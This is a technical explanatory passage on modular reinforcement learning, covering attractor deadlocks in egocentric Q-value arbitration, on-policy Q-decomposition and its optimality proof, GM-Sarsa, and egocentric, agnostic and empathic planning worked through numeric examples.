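Two fruits are safe because a step towards one gains more than it loses by delaying the other. Compared with staying put, the step brings one fruit forward by a turn, which gains 1 − γ. It delays each other fruit from the second step to the third, which loses γ − γ², or γ(1 − γ). The loss per fruit is smaller than the gain at any discount factor below 1, because a turn's delay takes less, in absolute terms, from a reward that is already further away. Two delayed fruits can outweigh the gain if 2γ is above 1, and three can if 3γ is above 1.

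This works even if the fruits in the corridor differ in distance or value. Stepping towards the fruit with the higher discounted value is always better than staying. The step also increases the difference between the two fruits' discounted values, so the agent continues in the same direction until it eats.

The thresholds don't depend on the distance to the fruits either, as long as all the fruits are equally far away. But with longer corridors, an attractor affects more than one square. Suppose the fruits lie at the ends of four corridors, three steps from the crossing, and the discount factor is 0.9. These are the totals along the northern corridor.

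| Position | Continue north | Stay | Return towards the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the crossing | 2.778 | 2.916 | – |
| One step north | 2.671 | 2.778 | 2.916 |
| Two steps north | 2.594 | 2.671 | 2.778 |

An agent that starts two steps up the northern corridor, right beside a fruit, walks back to the crossing and stops there. Returning keeps all four modules' predictions fairly high, but none of those predictions accounts for the agent never leaving. Similarly, the Pac-Boy agent walked to the middle of its maze and waited for the ghosts.

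### Tasks that have no attractors

Laroche and colleagues prove two conditions under which attractors can't occur. The first concerns what each action does to the modules that didn't want it. They call a module progressive if, in every state and for every action a,

Qⱼ(s, a) ≥ γ max Qⱼ(s, a′)

In words, no action is worse for the module than losing a turn. If every module is progressive, adding these inequalities over the modules shows that the total for any action is at least γ times the sum of the modules' best values. That is the total for losing a turn, so no action ranks below losing a turn and no state is an attractor.

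Scheduling can meet this condition. Suppose a machine can work on one of two jobs at each step. When it works on the first job, the second makes no progress but doesn't fall behind, so the second job's module loses exactly one turn. Navigation fails the condition because a step away from a fruit is worse than standing still. Any task that can end with some goals incomplete also fails it, such as the two-goal example, where taking goal 2 leaves module 1 with nothing.

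An agent without attractors keeps making progress, but it may do so in the wrong order. Suppose job A takes ten steps and gives a reward of 3 on completion, while job B takes one step and gives a reward of 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, job A's module assigns a value of 3 × 0.9⁹, or about 1.162, to starting its job, and job B's module assigns a value of 1 to starting its own.

| First action | Total of egocentric values | True value |
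|---|---|---|
| Work on job A | 2.062 | 1.511 if the machine finishes A first |
| Work on job B | 2.046 | 2.046 |
| Stay idle | 1.946 | 1.841 |

The total for job B is exact, since only one job remains after it. The total for job A is too high, because job B's module predicts that its job will be next, when that job actually has to wait ten steps. Job A's value rises as it nears completion, so the arbitrator continues with it to the end. Both modules are progressive and the machine finishes both jobs, but it earns about a quarter less than it could have by doing the short job first.

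The second condition, which covers navigation, requires that the agent can undo any action with another, that no module ever receives a negative reward, and that the discount factor is at most 1/(|A| − 1), where |A| is the number of actions.

For the proof, sort the modules in state s by their favourite action, counting a module with several favourites under just one of them. Let S be the sum of all the modules' best values. Find the action whose supporters' best values add up to the most, and call that sum G. If the agent takes this action, its supporters get G. Every other module could at worst have the agent undo the move and start again from s two steps later. It would have lost nothing but time, since no reward is negative, so it values the action at no less than γ² times its best value. The total for the action is therefore at least

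G + γ²(S − G)

The total for staying is γS. Subtracting this gives

(1 − γ) × [G − γ(S − G)]

The action ranks at least as high as staying if this is not negative, which requires G to be at least γ times the combined best values of all the other modules. Those modules support at most |A| − 1 other actions, and the group supporting each action is worth at most G, so their combined value is at most (|A| − 1)G. The condition therefore holds whenever the discount factor γ is at most 1/(|A| − 1).

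(Eating a fruit is not an action that the agent can undo. But that matters only to the fruit's own module, which supported the action. For the other modules, the agent's position is all that has changed, and the agent can walk back.)

An intermediate step in this proof is more informative than the final bound. With a discount factor of 0.9, G has to be at least 0.9 times the rest, or about 47% of the total. The agent is therefore safe in any state where nearly half of the value lies in one direction. It is at risk where rewards surround it on several sides, such as in the middle of a maze full of fruit.

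### How short-sighted the safe agent is

If the agent has four actions, the bound on the discount factor is 1/3. Laroche and colleagues note that the crossing with four fruits becomes an attractor once the discount factor exceeds 1/3, so the theorem's bound can't be raised without further assumptions.

They also relax the bound to 1/(|A| − 2) for an agent that must be able to stay in the attractor. No module with anything to gain prefers the action of staying put, so the proof has one fewer group to count. The threshold with three fruits and a wall is 1/2 because one of the agent's four actions runs into the wall. At the crossing, the agent has four moves and the option to stay, which makes five actions, so the relaxed bound is 1/3.

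An agent with a discount factor of 1/3 hardly looks ahead. A reward is worth a third as much to it one step later and 1/243 as much five steps later, so it prefers a reward of 1 now to a reward of 200 in five steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later reward would be worth about 118. More actions tighten the bound further. If the agent could also move diagonally, it would have eight moves and the option to stay, and the relaxed bound would be 1/7.

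A designer can give the modules a small discount factor even if the real task calls for a large one. This may remove the deadlock, but the modules are then solving a different problem, and the agent may pass up large distant rewards for small ones nearby. How much this hurts performance depends on the task. Heading for the nearest fruit works reasonably well in a maze full of fruit, but very badly when the agent's only large reward is twenty steps away.

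The bound also holds only if the agent can undo its moves quickly. Laroche and colleagues give the example of a car on top of a hill with an equal goal on each side. The car can go left, go right or do nothing. With three actions, the relaxed bound is 1, so if the car could undo each move in one step, it would be safe at every discount factor below 1. But a car rolls down a hill faster than it climbs back up. If it reaches either goal in one step and then needs four steps to get over the hill to the other, going left has a total of 1 + γ⁴. With a discount factor of 0.9, that is 1.66, compared with 1.8 for doing nothing, so the car stays on top of the hill. The longer the climb, the closer the situation comes to the two-goal example, in which there is no way back.

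### Agents that keep moving and agents that have to leave

A deadlocked agent can keep moving. Laroche and colleagues place the player in a two-by-two square of cells surrounded by eight fruits, two along each side. The player cannot stay in place. From any of the four cells, two moves lead to another cell of the square and two lead onto a fruit.

Take the cell in the bottom left corner. Two fruits are one step away, four are two steps away and two are three steps away, so the modules' best values add up to 2 + 4γ + 2γ². Moving north or east puts the agent in a cell that is a mirror image of the first, with the same distances. The total for such a move is γ times that sum:

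2γ + 4γ² + 2γ³

Moving south or west eats a fruit but takes the agent further from most of the others. The total is

1 + γ + γ² + 3γ³ + 2γ⁴

The first total minus the second equals (2γ − 1)(1 + γ)²(1 − γ), so staying inside the square has the higher total if the discount factor γ is above 1/2. With a discount factor of 0.9, the totals are 6.50 and 6.21. The agent wanders from cell to cell and never eats anything, although it could eat all eight fruits in eleven steps.

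Laroche and colleagues call such a group of states an attractor set. Moving between the cells plays the same role as staying put did before. It creates the same difficulty for the strict definition, because the total for a move within the square exactly equals the total for losing a turn. The relevant comparison is between moves that stay in the set and moves that accomplish something.

Some attractors, which Laroche and colleagues call unstable, are harmless because the agent can't remain in them. At the crossing with a fruit one step away on each side, an agent that can't stay put must step onto a fruit. It then has to return to the crossing to reach the others, and it eats all four in seven steps, the fewest possible. Removing the option to stay doesn't help when the corridors are longer. The agent has to step into a corridor, but returning then has the highest total, so it goes back and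 forth between the crossing and the first square of a corridor.

Adding a seemingly harmless action can also turn an unstable attractor into a stable one. In the earlier example of the goal module and the guard module, the best total at B was 2, for grabbing, while the modules' separate best values were 12 and 0. B is therefore an attractor, since 2 is less than 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, but the agent had no option to wait there, so it grabbed. If it could also wait, waiting would score 10.8. The agent would give up the 3 at A, walk to B and wait there forever, and its return would fall from 1.8 to 0.

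### Deadlock and indecision

Laroche and colleagues compare attractors with the paradox of Buridan's ass, a donkey that is equally hungry and thirsty and stands halfway between food and water. It has no reason to prefer one to the other, so it never chooses, and dies. The resemblance is fairly superficial. The donkey is stuck because its two best options are tied, and it could save itself by tossing a coin.

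An agent can deadlock without a tie between actions. With goals worth 10 and 2, the totals are 10.8 for staying, 10 for goal 1 and 2 for goal 2. When the two goals are equal, they tie for second place behind staying, so a rule that breaks ties at random never applies. In the square with eight fruits, such a rule does apply, but it only decides which way the agent wanders.

Laroche and colleagues conclude that adding randomness to the system will not help. This is certainly right for ties, but less clear for agents that occasionally act at random, as learning agents usually do. In the two-goal example, such an agent would eventually take a goal by chance, so a designer who watched it only during training might not notice the deadlock until the random actions stopped. Random actions help much less at the crossing with the longer corridors, because the agent undoes each one on its next step.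 To eat a fruit, it would need three random steps in a row in the same direction. If one step in ten is random and each of five actions is equally likely, that happens about once in 30,000 steps.

Deadlock also differs from dithering, in which an agent keeps switching between goals. For example, an agent might be in a corridor with a fruit three steps away on either side, and an arbitrator that lets the two modules take turns choosing the action. The agent would step left, then right, then left again, and reach neither fruit. Each step would make sense as a way to reach one of the fruits, and the agent would succeed if it kept going in the direction it started. If the arbitrator instead sums the modules' values, the agent does keep going in this corridor, because the first step makes the nearer fruit more attractive.

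The agent that moves back and forth near the crossing looks much like the one that dithers, but its totals never favour one fruit and then another. Once it is in a corridor, going back to the crossing has the highest total, so a rule that made it finish what it had started would have to override the arbitrator's ranking.

An agent can avoid the deadlock by not adding up its modules' values. Simpkins and Isbell use an arbitrator that learns which module should control the agent in each state, and the agent then takes that module's preferred action. In the two-goal example, neither module's preferred action is to stay, so the agent would take a goal whichever module was in control. The agent could still dither if the arbitrator kept switching control back and forth. However, the arbitrator learns from a separate reward for the agent as a whole, which discourages switching that never gets the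 bunny any food.

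## On-policy Q-decomposition and its optimality result

An egocentric module updates its values using the next action with the highest value by its own estimate. In Russell and Zimdars's Q-decomposition, every module instead uses the next action that the arbitrator has chosen. Each module still learns separately from its own reward, but all of them now evaluate the same policy, so their values add up correctly.

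### The procedure

Kropotov writes the algorithm out as pseudocode. Suppose the agent is in state s and has settled on action a. One cycle then goes like this:

1. The agent takes action a and arrives in state s′. Each module j observes s′ and its own reward, rⱼ.
2. Each module reports its Q-values for all the actions available in s′.
3. The arbitrator adds up the reports and selects the next action, a′. This is usually the action with the largest sum, but with a small probability ε (epsilon) the arbitrator picks at random, so that the agent keeps exploring.
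4. The arbitrator announces a′ to all the modules.
5. Each module updates its value for the action the agent has just taken:

Qⱼ(s, a) ← Qⱼ(s, a) + α [ rⱼ + γ Qⱼ(s′, a′) − Qⱼ(s, a) ]

The agent then takes a′, and the cycle starts again.

A Q-learning module could update before step 3, because it picks its own target action. The new method therefore needs one extra message per step. No module needs information about another module's reward or values, or about why the arbitrator chose an action. The method avoids the mistake Kropotov calls the "illusion of control".

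The Sarsa update in step 5 removes the bias only because a′ comes from the arbitrator. If FindFood trained by itself with Sarsa, it would always choose the next action itself, and once its random steps had faded out, it would learn the same egocentric values as with Q-learning.

Later work doesn't always keep this part of the method. *Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) credits Russell and Zimdars with splitting the reward into terms, and mentions "Q-decomposition" as another name for the general approach. But it solves each subtask in isolation before adding the values, which makes those values egocentric.

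### Why the sum is exact

Take any fixed policy, and let a′ be the action it selects in the next state. Module j's value under this policy satisfies

Qⱼ(s, a) = E[ rⱼ + γ Qⱼ(s′, a′) ]

This equation contains no maximum, and a′ is the same for every module. Adding up the modules' equations, with T for the total and r for the whole reward, gives

T(s, a) = E[ r + γ T(s′, a′) ]

This is the equation for the whole agent's value under the policy, and it has only one solution when γ is below 1. The total is therefore the return the agent will actually get. The value of a fixed policy is linear in the reward, so adding two rewards adds their values. Optimal values lack this property because changing the reward may change the optimal policy.

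The same addition works for the learning rule. If all the modules use the same learning rate, their updates add up to

T(s, a) ← T(s, a) + α [ r + γ T(s′, a′) − T(s, a) ]

which is the Sarsa update for a single learner that receives the whole reward. The bunny's step east is an example. FindFood's Sarsa target was 0.44 and AvoidWolf's was 0.55, for a sum of 0.99. A single learner would receive a total reward of 0 for that step and would value the next action, south, at 1.1, so its target would be 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99. With Q-learning, the modules' targets were 0.80 and 0.55. Their sum, 1.35, is too high by 0.36, which is the disagreement gap of 0.4 discounted by one step.

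The arbitrator chooses actions using only the totals, so the modular agent also behaves identically to a single Sarsa learner that starts with the same totals in its table and faces the same random events. Both pick the same first action and make the same update to the total, so they pick the same second action, and so on. Any proof about a Sarsa agent's behaviour therefore applies to this modular agent too.

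According to Kropotov, Sarsa with a table of values converges to the optimal values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state, the learning rate shrinks suitably, and the agent gradually stops taking random actions.

It may seem odd that the agent becomes optimal when no module looks for the best action. The arbitrator does that for all of them. Suppose the modules have learned the exact values of the current policy. If some action in some state has a higher total than the policy's own action, switching to it raises the return from that state and doesn't lower it anywhere else. If no such action exists, the policy already picks the action with the largest total everywhere. The equation for T then becomes

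T(s, a) = E[ r + γ max T(s′, a′) ]

which is the equation for the optimal values, Q⋆. The maximum is back, but it now applies to the sum. In practice the arbitrator switches actions before the modules have finished evaluating the old policy, which is why the full convergence proof is harder than this argument.

### The two-goal example under the joint policy

In the two-goal example, egocentric modules with a discount factor of 0.9 gave staying put a total value of 1.8, and the agent stayed forever. Suppose instead that the agent's policy is to take goal 1 and that both modules have learned this policy's values.

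| Action | Module 1 | Module 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take goal 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Take goal 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Stay | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

Module 1's value for staying is still 0.9, since the agent will take goal 1 one step later. Module 2's value for staying is now 0, because the agent will then end the episode without taking goal 2. The total for staying falls from 1.8 to its true value of 0.9, which is less than the value of 1 for taking a goal.

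The two goals tie, so the arbitrator could also always choose goal 2, and the modules' values for staying would then be 0 and 0.9. If it chose between the goals at random with equal probability each time, the values would be 0.45 and 0.45. The total is 0.9 in every case. The total can therefore converge even if the individual modules' values don't, since those values could keep shifting if the arbitrator kept switching between equally good goals.

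On-policy learning corrects a policy of staying forever. Neither module receives a reward under that policy, so their values for staying fall toward 0. Taking a goal has a total value of 1, so the agent switches once the total for staying drops below that. Suppose the modules start from their egocentric values and the learning rate is 0.5. The agent stays, and the arbitrator's next choice is to stay again. Each module's target is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is below its current estimate of 0.9. Every such update lowers the estimate by 5%. After twelve of them, the total for staying is 0.97, and the arbitrator picks a goal the next time it chooses. A Q-learning module in the same position has a target of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, which equals its current estimate, so the estimate never changes.

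More generally, exact totals can't create an attractor. If the agent can stay in a state for no reward and then acts optimally, staying is worth γ times the best total in that state, which is less than the best total whenever that total is positive. So the agent needs no upper limit on its discount factor, unlike the egocentric agent, which was safe at the crossing with four fruits only if its discount factor was 1/3 or less.

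The guard module also no longer registers the penalty too late. With a penalty of 10, the arbitrator grabs at B, so the guard module values moving there at 0.9 × −10 = −9. The goal module still values the move at 10.8. The total is only 1.8, so the agent takes the 3 at A. With a penalty of 20, the arbitrator retreats at B, so both modules value the move at 0 and the agent again takes the 3.

### What the result requires

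The optimality result applies to the sum of the modules' rewards, so the designer has to choose rewards that add up to the intended one. Some rewards are hard to split this way. If the agent earns a reward of 1 only for delivering two parts together, that reward can't be written as the sum of one reward for the first part and another for the second. The designer has to give at least one module a reward that depends on both parts.

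A split can also have the wrong proportions. Simpkins and Isbell score their bunny separately from its modules' rewards, giving it 1 for a meal, 0.5 for an uneventful step and 0 for meeting the wolf. The modules' rewards for these events add up to 1.1, 0 and −1.1. Dividing those sums by 2.2 and adding 0.5 gives the scores. Because the bunny world never ends, adding a constant to every step doesn't affect which policy is best, so a policy that maximises the discounted sum of the modules' rewards also maximises the discounted score.

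If the programmer borrows an AvoidWolf module whose rewards are ten times as large, the sums become 2.0, 0.9 and −10.1. Compared with an uneventful step, a meal still adds 1.1, but meeting the wolf now subtracts 11. Q-decomposition will still find the optimal policy for these rewards, but that policy will make the bunny far more timid than the programmer intended.

Shelton (2000), in *Balancing Multiple Sources of Reward in Reinforcement Learning*, objects to combining rewards into one number. He argues that it can throw away vital information and lead to incorrect solutions, for instance when an agent serves several users. If one action gives two users rewards of 10 and 0 and another gives them 4 and 5, the sum favours the first, though many people would prefer the second. *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming* (2006) argues that real-world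 modules are better described as having different, possibly conflicting goals than as sharing one goal. Both papers question the choice to maximise a sum, not the theorem about how to do so.

Each module also has to observe its own reward. If the agent sees only the total, it must work out each module's share. Rothkopf and Ballard (2010) study this credit assignment problem for agents with several goals.

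The modules have to share a discount factor too. Suppose module 1 uses 0.9 and module 2 uses 0.5. In some state, the agent can take an immediate reward of 3 for module 2 or a path to a reward of 4 for module 1 three steps later. The totals are 3 and 4 × 0.9³, or about 2.92, so the arbitrator chooses the first. One step earlier, the same two outcomes are worth 1.5 and 2.62, so the second is better. Each module correctly predicts its own discounted reward, but no policy is best from both states, so the agent has no optimal policy to converge to. This reversal can't happen with a single discount factor, because moving one step back multiplies both totals by the same number.

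The proof assumes that every module receives the full state and stores its values in a table. If FindFood's input leaves out the wolf, its table has a single entry for situations in which the arbitrator will act differently. The proof also doesn't cover neural networks or other approximations, even when they receive the full state.

The exploration conditions require the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often and yet become greedy. Suppose both modules in the two-goal example start with values of 0.9 for staying and 0 for taking either goal. The total for staying shrinks by 5% at each update but never reaches 0, so an arbitrator that always picked the largest total would never try a goal or learn that it was worth 1.

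The arbitrator can meet both conditions by picking at random with probability 1/n on its nth visit to a state. The expected number of random picks is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit even though random picks become less likely with each visit. If the probability were 1/n² instead, the expected number would never exceed about 1.64, and the agent might never try some actions.

If the agent explores at a constant rate, the modules learn the value of the exploring policy. Suppose a path leads to a reward of 9 and a ledge to a reward of 10. On the ledge, three of the four actions get the agent across, and the fourth sends it over the edge, with a penalty of 100. If one action in ten is random, the agent falls one time in 40. Without discounting, the ledge's value is 39/40 × 10 = 9.75 in the goal module and −2.5 in the guard module. The total is 7.25, which is less than the path's 9,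 so the agent takes the path.

That choice is right as long as the agent keeps acting at random, but wrong once it stops acting randomly. The total is exact during the random phase, so the egocentric bias isn't the cause. A single Sarsa learner would make the same choice.

The learning rates must satisfy what Kropotov calls the Robbins-Monro conditions. They must sum to infinity, so that the learner can correct an initial error of any size, and their squares must have a finite sum, so that random fluctuations fade. The first condition determines whether the agent escapes the two-goal deadlock without random actions. If the learning rate is 1/n at the nth update, the total for staying falls from 1.8 to below 1 after about 180 updates. If it is 1/n², the total levels off near 1.52 and the agent stays forever. A constant learning rate of 0.5 lets the agent escape much faster, but in a task with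 random rewards it leaves the values fluctuating indefinitely.

All the modules should also use the same learning rate at each step. With different rates, the sum of their values would still converge to the correct value for a fixed policy, but the combined update would no longer be a single Sarsa update, so the proof wouldn't apply directly.

Sarsa evaluates the policy that produces its data, so the modules can't simply learn from old logs. However, *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derives an off-policy update that follows the arbitrator's policy.

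### The parallel proposal, GM-Sarsa

Sprague and Ballard proposed GM-Sarsa(0) in the same year. They credit Humphrys and Karlsson with independently introducing the idea of using Q-values to settle conflicts between goals in the 1990s. According to Kropotov, the earlier approach learned each module's values with Q-learning, and both 2003 papers proposed Sarsa instead to remove the illusion of control.

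Russell and Zimdars break one agent into simpler modules and prove that this preserves optimality, while Sprague and Ballard start with several tasks and claim only to find good approximate solutions to the combination. If every module sees the full state and the task's reward is the sum of the modules' rewards, the two algorithms are the same, and the optimality result applies to both.

Sprague and Ballard's own applications don't meet those conditions. In *Eye Movements for Reward Maximization*, they simulate a pedestrian with three modules, which keep it on the sidewalk, avoid obstacles and collect litter. The pedestrian walks at a steady pace, and every 300 milliseconds it turns 15 degrees left or right or goes straight, whichever has the largest summed value. Each module tracks two numbers. The obstacle module tracks the distance and angle to the nearest obstacle, and has no information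 about litter that might draw the pedestrian towards that obstacle. Sprague and Ballard accordingly write that the whole task's Q-value is "approximately equal" to the sum of the modules' Q-values.

They also give a practical reason for using Sarsa here. Distances and angles vary continuously, so the modules need some form of approximation, and Sarsa had worked well with approximation in earlier experiments.

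### Why modules report values instead of recommending actions

Russell and Zimdars also argue that modules should report values rather than recommend actions. Recommendations, like votes, can fail to reveal a good compromise. Suppose two modules have learned the following values under the joint policy.

| Action | Module 1 | Module 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| South | 0 | 10 | 10 |
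| East | 8 | 8 | 16 |

Module 1 would recommend north and module 2 would recommend south, but east is by far the best action for the agent. An arbitrator that had to choose between the two recommendations would lose 6 whichever it chose.

It wouldn't help if the arbitrator also received each module's value for its top action, since both values are 10. *Towards Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Common Sense* (2018) considers an arbitrator that picks the action with the single largest value from any module, and rejects it because it ignores lower values that may still matter. In this example, those lower values are the two 8s.

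Full rankings would be better, but still not enough to identify the best action. Both modules rank east second whether it is worth 8 or 1 to each of them, yet east is the best action at 8, with a total of 16, and the worst at 1, with a total of 2.

The pedestrian also uses its modules' values to decide where to look. Sprague, Ballard and Robinson point out in *Modeling Embodied Visual Behaviors* that its heading can be a compromise between modules, but its gaze can't. Only one module receives new visual information at each step. To choose which one, the agent estimates how much return it would lose on average if it chose a heading without updating that module's information, and it looks where the loss would be greatest. It watches an obstacle while approaching it, then turns its attention back to the sidewalk and the litter. The agent couldn't calculate these losses if the modules only recommended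 headings.

The price of using values is that they have to be on the same scale. Simpkins and Isbell describe an impossibility result, based on Arrow's theorem about voting, for agents with three or more actions. It lists five reasonable properties and shows that no arbitrator can have all of them:

- It works for any set of modules.
- It picks an action that every module prefers.
- Its choice between two actions doesn't depend on whether a third is available.
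- No single module always gets its way.
- Multiplying one module's values by a constant doesn't change the choice.

A summing arbitrator has the first four properties but not the last. This tradeoff is reasonable if one designer writes all the rewards, but it becomes a serious limitation when the modules come from different programmers.

Simpkins and Isbell's own arbitrator, which puts one module in control at a time, doesn't depend on the scale of the modules' values. But in the example above, the agent would never go east, because east is not the highest-valued action for either module.

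The ability to find a compromise also traps the egocentric agent. In the two-goal example, each module valued staying put at 0.9 and its preferred action at 1, so the arbitrator treated staying put as a compromise, just as it treats east here. East is a real compromise because both values of 8 are for the same future, whereas the two values of 0.9 were for different futures.

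## Egocentric, agnostic and empathic planning compared

Q-decomposition corrects the egocentric modules' assumption about who chooses the next action. Laroche and colleagues compare three assumptions a module can make about that action: that the module will choose it (egocentric planning), that it will be chosen at random (agnostic planning), or that the arbitrator will choose it (empathic planning).

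### Three targets for the same update

The three methods share the same update rule and differ only in module j's target:

Egocentric target: rⱼ + γ max Qⱼ(s′, a′)

Agnostic target: rⱼ + γ × average of Qⱼ(s′, a′) over all actions a′

Empathic target: rⱼ + γ Qⱼ(s′, a⁺)

Here a⁺ is the action with the largest total value in s′, summed over all modules. The arbitrator chooses this action when it isn't exploring.

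The bunny's step east shows how the three kinds of planning differ. In the new square, with food to the north and the wolf behind it, FindFood's values for the four moves average 0.7 and AvoidWolf's average 0.075. The arbitrator chooses south. With a discount factor of 0.9, the targets for the step east are as follows.

| Method | FindFood | AvoidWolf | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egocentric | 0.80 | 0.55 | 1.35 |
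| Agnostic | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| Empathic | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.99 |

The empathic sum matches the correct total of 0.99, and the agnostic sum is too low. But FindFood's agnostic target is higher than its empathic one. A bunny that moves at random sometimes goes north and eats, while the arbitrator never sends it there. An agnostic module can thus overestimate its own reward even when the sum across modules is too low.

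All three targets are special cases of one formula. *Sequence Compression Speeds Up Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) combines Q-decomposition with Expected Sarsa, a version of Sarsa that averages the values of the possible next actions, weighted by the policy's probability of taking each one. If the policy always takes the action with the module's highest Q-value, this average is the egocentric target. If all actions are equally likely, it is the agnostic target, and if the policy always takes a⁺, it is the empathic one. For an agent that explores, the paper specifies probabilities based on the total Q-values. If each module based them on its own Q-values instead, the modules would be close to egocentric.

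A correct total thus requires that the modules evaluate the same policy and that the agent will follow that policy. Egocentric planning generally meets neither condition, agnostic planning meets only the first, and empathic planning meets both.

### What agnostic modules add up to

Averaging, unlike taking a maximum, can be done before or after adding. The sum of the modules' averages is the average of their sums. Adding up the agnostic equations therefore gives

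T(s, a) = E[ r + γ × average of T(s′, a′) over all actions a′ ]

This equation gives the whole agent's value if it takes action a now and acts at random from then on. A single learner would calculate the same total for the random policy, so dividing the task into modules introduces no error. The equation has no sum of maxima, so disagreement between modules doesn't inflate the total.

In the two-goal example, the random policy takes each of the three actions with probability one third. Module 1's average value in this state, v, therefore satisfies v = (1 + 0 + 0.9v)/3, which gives v = 1/2.1, or about 0.476. Each module assigns staying a value of 0.9v, or about 0.429. The total for staying is about 0.857, compared with 1 for taking a goal, so the agent takes a goal.

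Laroche and colleagues conclude that agnostic planning has no attractors. The policy improvement theorem, which showed how Sarsa modules improve their policy, also guarantees that an agnostic agent does at least as well as one that acts at random. Where eight fruits surround a two-by-two square, an agent that wandered inside the square forever would earn nothing, while one that moved at random would eventually eat something, so the agnostic agent can't get trapped there, whatever its discount factor.

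But doing at least as well as a random policy is a low standard. Unlike Sarsa modules, which evaluate the improved policy, agnostic modules keep evaluating the random one however well the agent behaves.

As a result, an agnostic module gives distant rewards almost no value. Suppose an agent can only move left or right in a long corridor, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. An egocentric module multiplies a fruit's value by 0.9 for each extra step of distance. An agnostic module multiplies it by about 0.63, because an agent that moves at random takes so long to reach the fruit. (In general, the agnostic module's factor is (1 − √(1 − γ²))/γ.) A fruit ten steps away is worth about 0.39 to the egocentric module and 0.01 to the agnostic one. In this respect, the agnostic agent behaves as if its discount factor were much smaller.

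### The bridge

Danger causes more serious errors, because an agent that acts at random near a danger is likely to run into it. Laroche and colleagues mention that an agnostic agent would avoid crossing a bridge.

Suppose the agent is at the start of a short bridge. It can exit for a reward of 0.2 or step onto the middle of the bridge for no immediate reward. From the middle, it has four actions: one takes it across for a reward of 1, one takes it back to the start, and two send it over the side for a reward of −10. Exiting, crossing and falling all end the task. The discount factor is 0.9.

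A sensible agent steps on and then crosses, so stepping on is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. To find its value under random play, call that value x. The start is then worth (0.2 + x)/2 on average, and going back to it from the middle is worth 0.9 times as much. This gives

x = 0.9 × [ 1 + 0.9 × (0.2 + x)/2 − 10 − 10 ] / 4

and so x is about −4.73. The agnostic agent exits for 0.2.

If a goal module receives the positive rewards and a guard module receives the penalties, the agnostic values at the start are these.

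| Action | Goal module | Guard module | Total | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Step on | 0.27 | −5.01 | −4.73 | 0.9 |

Both modules' values for stepping onto the bridge are too low. The goal module's value is 0.27 instead of 0.9, because an agent that moves at random usually falls before it gets across. The guard module's value is −5.01 instead of 0, because it includes falls that the arbitrator would never choose. In the middle of the bridge, the total for crossing is 1 and the total for jumping off is −10, so the arbitrator would cross, but the agent never gets that far.

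With the other numbers unchanged, the agnostic agent steps onto the bridge only if the penalty for a fall is less than about 0.15, so even a small penalty keeps it off.

The egocentric agent plans correctly on this bridge. Crossing is the best plan for the goal module, and it is equally good for the guard module because it avoids every penalty. Since one policy is best for both, the egocentric total of 0.9 is exact. Egocentric planning goes wrong when modules disagree about what to do, and agnostic planning goes wrong when random actions lead to penalties, so replacing one with the other exchanges one kind of error for another.

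An agnostic agent can also stand still forever, though for a different reason than an egocentric one. Suppose the agent can't exit but can wait at the start for no reward. Under random play, the total is about −4.29 for waiting and −5.24 for moving forward. Both are negative because random play eventually takes the agent onto the bridge, and waiting delays this. The agent therefore waits on every step and earns 0, when it could have earned 0.9. The policy improvement theorem still holds, since 0 is better than what a random policy would earn. A single learner that evaluated the random policy would also freeze, so the division into modules isn't the cause.

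The agnostic total is a lower bound on the true optimal value, because no policy can beat the best one, and it can be used alongside the egocentric upper bound. Unlike Singh and Cohn's lower bound, it remains valid when rewards can be negative. But the agnostic and egocentric bounds can be far apart. For stepping onto the bridge, they are −4.73 and 0.9.

### Empathic planning and the optimality equation

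In 2017, Laroche and colleagues presented empathic planning as new and said it was inspired by the on-policy algorithms of Russell and Zimdars and of Sprague and Ballard. They proved that if every module receives the full state, the modules' values add up to the optimal values for the whole task.

The proof takes three lines. Adding up the modules' equations gives

T(s, a) = E[ r + γ Σ Qⱼ(s′, a⁺) ]

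All the modules use the same action a⁺, so the sum inside the brackets is the total for that action:

T(s, a) = E[ r + γ T(s′, a⁺) ]

By definition, a⁺ is the action with the largest total, so its total is the maximum:

T(s, a) = E[ r + γ max T(s′, a′) ]

This is the agent's own optimality equation, and its only solution is Q⋆.

If the modules share a learning rate, their updates add up to those of a single learner, as they did with Sarsa. Here that learner is an ordinary Q-learner, so the sum of the modules' values converges whenever the Q-learner would.

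The three methods give very different totals in the examples so far. The table below adds the earlier choice between taking 3 at A and moving to B. Each row compares a questionable action with the agent's best alternative.

| Action | Egocentric | Agnostic | Empathic | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay (two goals) | 1.8 | 0.857 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Move from A to B | 10.8 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 3 |
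| Step onto the bridge | 0.9 | −4.73 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

The empathic totals are the true values in every row. The egocentric agent chooses wrongly in the first two rows and the agnostic agent in the last.

On-policy Q-decomposition also reaches the optimum, but only if the agent gradually stops exploring. Empathic modules don't need this condition, because they update toward the value of the arbitrator's best action even when the arbitrator picks a random one. In the example with the path and the ledge, exploration lowered the on-policy total for the ledge to 7.25, so the agent took the path. Empathic modules give the ledge a total of 10, which is correct for an agent that no longer explores.

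This lowers the agent's reward during training. An empathic agent that still takes one random action in ten chooses the ledge and earns 7.25 on average, when the path would earn it 9. That may not matter to a designer who trains in simulation, but on-policy values are more useful for an agent that has to learn on a real ledge or will always act with some randomness.

The empathic target still contains a maximum over learned values, so noise inflates it during learning, as in any Q-learning agent. *QSIM* (2026) shows that this bias can become severe in teams of separate agents, because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with team size. A modular agent has only one set of actions, however many modules it has. Empathic planning also lets some of the noise cancel. Suppose an agent has four modules and two actions, both worth 0 to every module, and each estimate is independently off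 by +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each egocentric module's maximum is 0.5 too high on average, so their sum is 2 too high. Empathic planning adds the modules' estimates before taking the maximum, so its total is only about 1.1 too high on average.

### Decomposed reward Q-learning

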